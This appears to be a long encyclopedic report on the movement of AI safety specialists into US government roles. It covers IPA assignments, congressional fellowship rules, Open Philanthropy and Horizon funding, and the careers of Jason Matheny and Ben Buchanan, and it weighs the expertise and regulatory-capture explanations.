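# The movement of AI safety specialists into government posts and advisory bodies

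## How AI specialists enter government and why this is disputed

Since about 2021, governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have brought in people who had worked on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They have taken posts in the White House, in congressional offices, on advisory panels and in AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. Some came from AI companies, and some have since joined them. The movement of people between government and the organisations it regulates, buys from or takes advice from is usually called the revolving door. Defence and finance have had a revolving door for decades. The AI version is unusual because many of the people know one another and one funder, with ties to two leading AI companies, has paid for much of their training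 and research.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Many safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists, and many effective altruists work on global health or farm animals, though press accounts often treat the two as one group. In this report, an "AI safety specialist" is anyone whose main work before their appointment concerned severe risks from advanced AI, whatever they call themselves. This definition will include a few people who would not want to be grouped with the others, but the alternative is to guess at people's private beliefs.

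Critics of these appointments speak of regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve a special interest instead of the public. The textbook case involves money or the promise of a job, but much of the criticism of AI specialists concerns cultural capture, which can occur without either because it works through shared assumptions, social ties and status.

### The shortage

Few people in the dispute deny that government lacks people who understand AI. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the sharpest critics of the newcomers, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on the subject. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government at less than 1%. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending a programme that fills this gap, so it had a reason to choose a striking figure. The figure also leaves out researchers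 who enter government later in their careers. Still, a low share is plausible given what government pays.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technologists and places them in policy jobs. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far below private-sector pay. Horizon deliberately kept salaries close to government levels to avoid attracting people who would leave once the fellowship ended. Pay pressure also affects more senior posts. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, capped what it would reimburse for borrowed experts at $181,500 in 2020. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, examined 11 agreements for *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) and found that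 DARPA had exceeded the cap in two.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 the White House had reported about 150 hires into AI roles, a figure Cruz cited that July in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Time later reported more than 200 hires over the administration's last 18 months. Much of their work had little to do with safety. They used AI to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. But these totals are small enough that even a programme the size of Horizon, with about 50 placements in government and think tanks by Founders Pledge's count, is a large supplier.

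Most of the 200 soon lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cuts, Time reported in 2025. The federal workforce shrank by 10.3% that year, a net loss of nearly 238,000 people, according to the Pew Research Center. Over 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications staff left, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). MeriTalk, using a narrower category, counted more than 17,000 departures, of which only 435 were layoffs and 8,910 were people who took the administration's deferred resignation offer. The Daily Beast, citing an analysis by the journal *Science*, reported that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology or health also left, 14% of the total at the end of 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute, lost more than 700 people,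 according to APS News (2026). By February 2026 the six departments and agencies that had lost the most technical staff were all advertising for replacements. These counts cover technical staff in general, not AI specialists specifically, but they make it hard to argue that the shortage has eased.

The "expertise" in short supply can mean three different things: knowing how models are built and tested, knowing how AI companies work from the inside, and knowing how to turn either into a bill, a rule or a budget line. A person can have one without the others. Zwetsloot ran into this problem in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He found that candidates who knew the technology had no policy experience and were risky to hire, so it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon's ten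 weeks of training accordingly cover how policy works rather than how neural networks work.

Knowledge of the companies is awkward to acquire because the best way to get it is to work at one. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that a Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers. Zwetsloot responds to such cases by saying that former employees are often quite critical of their old firms. Cruz's letter, by contrast, cites a National Security Council staffer's five years at Google DeepMind as a sign that officials are too close to the industry.

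### Six ways in

A few criminal statutes are the main rules for keeping private interests out of federal decisions. Under section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, officials may not take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Section 209 forbids outside pay for government work, sections 203 and 205 forbid representing others before the government, and section 207 restricts what people may do after they leave government. How far these rules apply, and how much the public can see, depends on how a person entered government.

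| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Financial disclosure | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring | The agency, by open competition or direct-hire authority | The agency | Public for senior posts, confidential for some others | All federal rules |
| IPA assignment | The agency, by agreement with the home employer | The home employer; the agency may refund all, some or none | Public if the post requires it, otherwise confidential or none | Federal conflict-of-interest statutes, including 208 |
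| Placement fellowship | The programme picks fellows; the host office picks among them | Usually the programme | Depends on the host | Those of the host: agency, House or Senate |
| Special government employee | The agency | The agency, or nobody | Usually confidential | 208 in full; lighter limits on outside work |
| Political appointment | The President or agency head; the Senate confirms the top posts | The agency | Usually public | All federal rules, plus a written ethics agreement for confirmed posts |
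| Unpaid advisory seat | The President or the agency | Nobody, apart from expenses | Confidential, or none for representatives | 208, except for representatives |

Special government employees may serve for up to 130 days in a year and keep a job elsewhere, and the ban on outside pay does not apply to them. Whether section 208 applies to members of federal advisory committees depends on a classification that few outsiders notice. Members appointed to give their own judgement count as special government employees, while those appointed to speak for an industry or a campaign group count as representatives. Representatives are exempt from section 208, on the reasoning that everybody knows whose interest they speak for.

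The IPA assignment, a temporary federal posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, has drawn the most criticism. An agency that wants an outside specialist first checks that the specialist's employer qualifies. Universities qualify, but one of a nonprofit's principal functions must be providing research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency certifies this from the nonprofit's founding documents and tax letter, and other agencies may then rely on the certificate indefinitely. The specialist must already have worked for that employer for 90 days in a career position. After the agency has checked the specialist's qualifications, background and finances, the agency, employer and specialist sign an agreement covering duties, conflict-of-interest law and costs. The posting can last two years, can be extended for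 two more, and ends at once if the specialist leaves the home employer. Under the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, agencies are not to use these assignments to help people change careers, which fits oddly with fellowships whose stated aim is to start people on careers in public service.

Only some placements under the Act use private money to pay public officials, although critics often describe the Act this way. Cruz's letter, for example, treats it as free talent for agencies. In the 53 agreements that GAO reviewed at the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA, the agency most often refunded all or most of the salary. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a White House AI adviser, whose salary Georgetown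 University paid and the government reimbursed every month. When the government reimburses the salary, any outside influence has to come through the choice of person or the job waiting for them afterward.

The scheme looks weakest in how people are chosen. GAO found that agencies most often made assignments through existing collaborations or individual professional relationships, without a formal announcement. This is quick, and may be sensible when a skill is rare, but it also lets a network with a few well-placed members keep recruiting from itself without breaking any rule. Section 208 covers the assignee's own holdings and the home employer's interests, but not the investments of a donor who funds that employer, though those investments are what worry people about AI policy.

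There is also no reliable government-wide count of assignees. GAO found that they made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies in every year from 2016 to 2020. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had come in on assignments between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database showed only one. GAO recommended that OPM start collecting the numbers. OPM objected to the burden on agencies, and GAO's follow-up listed the recommendation as still open in May 2024. So when Senator Cruz asked who had done the work of the executive order if agencies had hired only 150 people, and suggested that it was IPA staff, no central record could have confirmed or refuted this.

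### Congress has its own rules

Politico also reported that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, but the text of the law does not support this for the offices of senators and representatives or for committees. The definition of "Federal agency" in U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, the courts and a list of legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, that does not include those offices or committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the regulation in force in June 2026, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), repeats the statutory list and adds none. Fellows in Congress therefore fall under House and Senate rules, which are looser in some respects and stricter in one.

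Congressional ethics rules strictly limit what externally funded fellows may work on. House offices normally may not accept staff paid by someone else. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests, but offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In the manual's example, a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on company pay but may not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. The Senate rule, as quoted by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), bars fellows from working on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that pays them.

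It is unclear whether this applies to a philanthropic foundation with views on AI, since a foundation is neither a company nor an industry. On a broad reading, though, any fellow whose funder wants AI legislation should not work on AI legislation, and the fellowship would lose its purpose. Tim Stretton of POGO takes roughly the broad view, and told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon's programme does not exist to pursue policy goals and does not direct fellows to particular offices.

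Congress collects limited information about who pays its fellows. Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days must agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. Fellows file their own financial disclosures only if their pay exceeds a threshold, which the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) gave as $132,552, well over what Horizon pays. The House had no comparable rules when Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testified that it kept no records on fellows. Of 442 Senate reports filed between 2016 and 2018, about 14% did not name the source of the pay. Some named an intermediary. For example, one fellow listed the American Association for the Advancement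 of Science when the money came from an engineers' industry group. The current form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), asks for the "sponsoring service or organization", which a fellow can answer truthfully without naming the sponsor's funders.

### Open Philanthropy and the AI companies

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has usually funded the organizations that sponsor AI fellows. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who remain its main funders. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows in 2022. It also gave $97 million to CSET between 2019 and 2021, and more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises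 government, for work on AI and biosecurity.

Politico described the ties that Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz had to AI companies as of October 2023. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz also joined a $124 million investment round in 2021 for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

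The funder did not deny these ties but disputed what they meant. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and bought no equity, that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the idea of a profit motive was "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. These steps address private gain, but the money available for his giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's value, so a critic can make the same objection about the institution.

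### Expertise or capture

According to the expertise hypothesis, governments recruit from the AI safety community because some of its members have the necessary knowledge and will accept a public salary. If this is right, technical people outside the network should rate the recruits highly, the recruits should hold jobs that require their knowledge, and their advice should sometimes go against the companies' interests and disappoint the funder. The work should also suffer when they leave.

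If the capture hypothesis is right, connections decide who gets the job, policy favours the linked companies or the funder's worldview more than the evidence warrants, and appointees tend to move on to those same companies. Its supporters disagree about how policy would be skewed. Cruz expects heavy regulation that shields established firms from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expects talk of extinction to crowd out rules on bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. A single policy could therefore confirm one of these fears and refute the other.

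In the 2023 debate over licensing, Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those same companies and leave smaller ones free. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement is hard to reconcile with a single agenda run on behalf of both firms, though a policy can help a company that never asked for it.

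Cultural capture is harder to test. A sincere specialist might persuade a senator that advanced AI could be catastrophic whether or not capture had occurred. Agreement between specialists and their funders is also weak evidence, since donors tend to back people who already think as they do. Cases where technical judgement conflicts with the interests of the linked companies, and an official has to choose between them, are more informative.

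## Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and the Biden White House

Between January 2019 and December 2023, Jason Matheny founded a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money, coordinated technology policy in the White House, became head of the RAND Corporation and sat on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Ben Buchanan followed him from the think tank to the White House and stayed for all four years of the Biden administration. Senator Cruz and several news outlets have presented such careers as evidence that a donor with a stake in Anthropic gained influence over federal AI policy. Both men influenced policy, and some of that influence is documented, but the evidence that they acted for a donor or a company is much weaker. The partial exception is a period of less than two months in the autumn of 2023, when Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust while RAND staff were advising the White House on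 rules that would cover the company.

### CSET and the move to the White House

Matheny started in global health and turned to biosecurity after 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch. He later joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and became its director. While running it, Matheny (2017) urged an audience of effective altruists to consider government work. He argued that even a junior budget official might have a 10% chance of swaying a $10 billion decision, which is worth $1 billion in expectation. He recommended think tanks and contracting as other routes to influence government, advised people to keep moving between sectors, and asked anyone interested in national security or catastrophic risks to contact him.

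Eight years later, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who described this talk as the start of a plan. The official said Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview". A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny believed in a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The talk gives some support to both accounts. Matheny asked members of one movement to seek jobs with influence over budgets and policy, but he did so openly, and most of his examples concerned vaccines, farm animals, pathogens and nuclear weapons rather than AI.

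Matheny next went to CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* lists a founding grant of $55 million over five years, dated January 2019. Luke Muehlhauser, the grant officer, who later sat on Anthropic's board, announced the launch in February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a further $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, bringing the total for the three grants to $101.92 million. Politico and the Washington Examiner cite $97 million, which seems to combine the founding grant with a $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021. CSET then put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

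Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, but the Hewlett Foundation also made a two-year grant of $2 million in November 2019 for the centre's CyberAI programme, which Buchanan directed (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). Open Philanthropy's general support presumably paid for some of Buchanan's work too. A CSET spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

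CSET announced Matheny's move to the White House, which he joined in March 2021. He became a deputy assistant to the president, led national security work at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. By the time he left in June 2022, other former CSET staff were working for the National Security Council, the science office and Congress.

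### Who paid Buchanan

Matheny hired Buchanan through an IPA assignment, so Buchanan remained a Georgetown employee. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner obtained the papers on the arrangement under freedom of information law and published its account in April 2026.

So taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work, and the claim that a donor paid a White House official is wrong in this case. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded much of the institution where Buchanan gained the experience that made him an obvious hire. Its $38.92 million grant, which arrived after he had left for Washington, also sustained a job he could return to. An official who expects to go back to a think tank has some reason not to annoy its main funder. However, Buchanan did not end up there. He is now an assistant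 professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

Another appointment in the same White House comes closer to what critics describe. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, cited in a letter to the science office an internal email from August 2021 that Politico had reported. In the email, the office's deputy chief of staff for workforce wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a fellow named Marc Aidinoff. Schmidt Futures belonged to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had investments in several AI companies. Aidinoff was to join as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that Schmidt Futures supported, and six weeks into the fellowship he reportedly became the office's acting chief of staff. If that account is right, private money funded a White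 House official for a time, but it came from a different donor with a different network.

The hiring is easier to criticize than the pay. Matheny chose a subordinate from the think tank he had founded, and the Washington Examiner does not report whether he considered anyone else. Buchanan was plainly qualified. He had a doctorate from King's College London, had written on AI, cybersecurity and national security, and ran a research programme on how the three relate. But both the expertise and the capture hypotheses would predict the hiring of a good candidate from the hirer's own circle, so the appointment gives little reason to favour one over the other.

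Lawyers who have studied these assignments are less troubled by them than the senators are. In *Governing by Assignment*, Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) point out that assignees count as federal employees for most purposes, including ethics law. They note that the Biden administration also used assignments to fill the posts of National AI Director and head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. They think the risk depends heavily on the job, and they worry more about an assignee with the powers of a Senate-confirmed office than about one who evaluates a programme. They also want fuller public reporting on senior assignments. Buchanan's case supports that proposal, since he advised on national policy from inside the White House and five years passed before a newspaper could report who had covered his salary.

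Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said that Congress passed the 1970 Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

### The chip export controls

Buchanan is best known for helping to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and American companies design most of them, so the US government can slow Chinese developers by refusing export licences. The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the policy, and ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with acting before most people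 understood how much computing power would matter.

Matheny's part is less clear. He held the senior technology post while officials were developing their approach, but he left four months before the first rules came out. In October 2023 he told staff at an internal RAND meeting that their analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The remark is direct evidence that he believed RAND's work had reached the people writing the rules, but it does not establish which provisions the work changed or whether officials would have written them anyway.

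Critics see a conflict of interest in the links between CSET, Anthropic and the White House. Dustin Moskovitz, who had funded CSET through Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic in early 2021. At about the same time, two people from CSET joined the White House, and one of them later shaped the chip export controls. Shortly after Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to his administration asking it to keep the controls. The company has a commercial interest in them because they hold back Chinese rivals that would otherwise buy the same chips.

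The dates make it hard to treat Moskovitz's investment as the cause. Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant two years before Anthropic existed, and Matheny was already talking about the risks of emerging technologies in 2017. Washington's interest in chips also predated Anthropic. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut the Chinese manufacturer Huawei off from chips made with American tools.

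Many supporters of the controls had other reasons for wanting them. National security hawks, for example, fear that China will use AI to expand its military power. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office had also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's support is not fully independent evidence, because he had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Still, concern about Chinese military power can be explained without the influence of AI safety donors.

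The companies' positions also count against a simple commercial explanation. OpenAI competes with the same Chinese developers, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that American firms do not currently lack high-end chips. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just replied to a critic by citing his company's support for the controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that such choices had hurt Anthropic a good deal. Amodei conceded that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each choice.

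Open Philanthropy could still have influenced policy more gradually. It believed that advanced AI would become a security problem and paid for a think tank to study it, which increased the number of people who could turn that belief into rules. The Washington Examiner similarly argued that such funding makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy debates. Buchanan's compliance with ethics law does not resolve this concern, because section 208 does not cover the investments of a donor to his employer.

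### RAND and the executive order

Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, according to his *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), submitted to Congress. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at both the National Security Council and the science office, also moved to RAND that year. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million that May for biosecurity, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Among critics, Cruz put the sum at $16 million and described all of it as AI money, while The Daily Beast put Open Philanthropy's funding at $25 million in March 2024.

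Schneider's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* reports that RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $350 million, so the two grants came to a little over 4% of a year's income. They mattered more for AI work than that share suggests, because a chief executive can use discretionary money to build a team in a new field, which is harder with contracts that specify the product. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

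Alstott circulated a proposal to license AI developers in the same month as the first grant. On 19 April 2023 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay's founder, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Licensing would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He stressed that this was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, but it is less convincing when the draft had already gone to about 40 people who help write laws. The public could not weigh the advice or know who had given it.

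Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, but Congress did not adopt it. Altman favoured licensing, so critics can still argue that it would have suited one of the companies with ties to the donor. But Clark's opposition weakens the claim that RAND was promoting Anthropic's agenda, especially as Matheny was about to join Anthropic's trust.

RAND had more success with the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards. It also required companies building the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, their safety tests and the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At the October 2023 meeting, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed a key executive action due the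 following week. In 2025, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

How much of the order RAND staff wrote is disputed. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited a December 2023 Politico article on RAND's role. The article reported that RAND's senior information scientist (the post Alstott held) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. RAND had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts could both be true, since recommendations can be written as draft text. The Daily Beast corrected a claim that RAND drafted the whole order.

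Cruz overstated his evidence. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order, but the reported remark came from an internal meeting and concerned analysis that "informed" it. He also argued that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had given a Senate panel in September 2023. The overlap is suggestive, but an order with more than 100 tasks will include many experts' recommendations, and Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing. At least one provision had another origin. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre and co-wrote its report on securing model weights, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the order's rules on weights were already in voluntary commitments that the White House had secured months before the report. Nevo added that neither he nor his centre had been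 directly involved in the order, though that does not rule out Alstott's involvement.

Nevo found the criticism frustrating because RAND has advised policymakers for decades. Until recently, he said, effective altruists were also among the main groups working on AI security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. That explains the connections well, but not why the public learned of RAND's part from leaked remarks. Buchanan's assignment at least produced a signed agreement that a journalist could later request. Federal ethics statutes bind officials, but a think-tank researcher who sends draft text at an official's request usually has no comparable duty to disclose who funds the work.

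### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

In September 2023 Matheny became one of five initial members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that trustees have no financial interest in the company and serve one-year terms. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors at first and a majority within four years. Its purpose is to make the company balance stockholders' interests against those of the public. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees.

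Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the seat for potential conflicts and described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee". A trustee with no financial stake still has a duty to the trust and a reason to want the company to do well. In the weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND staff were advising the White House on rules for AI developers while Matheny ran RAND and helped oversee one of those developers. If he had no role in the order, as RAND says, the overlap may not have affected its text, but Alstott and the other researchers worked for him, and he controlled the grants that paid for much of RAND's AI work.

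Matheny resigned as a trustee in December 2023. The company's notice, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said he left to preempt any potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. This was a sensible remedy, though it came after the order. Nine months later, Cruz's letter of September 2024 still described him as a trustee. Neither Matheny nor Buchanan has moved from public office to a job at a linked company, the path that the capture hypothesis predicts most directly. Matheny remained at RAND, and Buchanan returned to academia.

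### After January 2025

Trump revoked the executive order within days of taking office. In May 2025 his Commerce Department dropped the "AI diffusion" rule, which Biden's officials had issued in their last days in office to cap chip sales to most countries. Anthropic's letter was not enough to save it. The older controls on China survived in weaker form, and an opinion piece in The Fulcrum complains that Nvidia can now profit from selling powerful chips there. RAND adapted, and by late 2025 its spokesperson was stressing how much of its research dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan.

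Some of the order's ideas came back in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software flaws, the Trump administration began considering oversight of advanced models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). The renamed AI Safety Institute agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. In June Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced systems.

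This is some evidence that the Biden officials had identified a real problem, since people with no loyalty to them responded similarly once they saw what a model could do. But the confirmation was not fully independent, because the Biden administration had created the institute that ran the tests, and Anthropic had made the model that caused the alarm. Anthropic still faced restrictions that same month, when the government barred foreigners from using its new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

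## Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Matheny and Buchanan entered government in senior posts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed about 100 people at lower levels in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and many of them had never held a policy job. Critics say this gives Horizon's first donor a role in writing AI law. Their criticism of Horizon's disclosure is well supported, since outsiders still cannot tell where much of its money comes from. They have much less evidence of donor control. Fellows have worked on policies that the donor cares about, but nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill on a donor's behalf.

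### From a trial project to 100 fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, earned a doctorate in political science and worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET. There he got to know Open Philanthropy, the think tank's main funder. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial fellowship in 2022 because he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity. After one round, Horizon became independent, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's senior director for programmes also came from CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner.

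Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that, even in the trial year, the organization played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to produce a specific policy outcome. That would exclude a donor who wanted a particular bill, but it would do little to exclude one who wants more people in Washington to take AI risk seriously and expects Horizon to supply them.

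Tax filings collected by the grants database Grantable show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or about 39%. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million, which together made up another 46%. Both manage accounts for donors whose names need not appear in these filings, so the couple's share could be higher than 39%. Horizon's named supporters in 2023 also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Horizon spent $4.2 million that year and had 11 employees, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ.

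In a job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35 in training, its largest group yet. By July 2026 it described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from 85 in its call from the previous summer, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. It also says that its events, advice and headhunting have reached over 1,000 people and led to "many dozens" of job moves. Adding those moves to the fellows probably gives more than 150 people whom Horizon has helped into policy jobs. That total is a poor guide to how many people in government owe their post to Horizon, because Horizon selected, trained and paid the fellows, while some of the others may have had only a conversation or an introduction.

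A separate programme, the Career Accelerator, began in 2025. It offers part-time remote mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 per person. Its first two groups had more than 60 participants, and Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more a year.

### Selection, training and pay

Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Those accepted train part-time from January to March, mostly online, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting policy specialists. In April and May they approach host offices, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. Horizon starts paying them when the placement begins, usually in summer, and the host directs all their work. These details come from Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, reprinted in Binghamton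 University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Horizon decides which fellows offices can choose from, but it cannot assign a fellow to a particular senator because the fellow and the office must both agree.

Junior fellows serve for six months. Fellows and senior fellows serve for a year and may be able to renew for another. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could start work on AI security in the executive branch as soon as possible (Ogar 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

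| Level | Usual experience | Where they work | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | Executive branch, Congress or think tank | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | Executive branch, Congress or think tank | $190,000 or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | Executive branch | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
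| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | Executive branch | $250,000 or more |

Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, when Horizon deliberately kept salaries close to government levels. The new programme's starting salary of $250,000 is hard to reconcile with that policy. Horizon would presumably answer that the programme has a different purpose, since it recruits experienced people to fill urgent gaps. Still, a fellow who would take a large pay cut by joining the host's own staff has more reason to stay on good terms with whoever is paying them.

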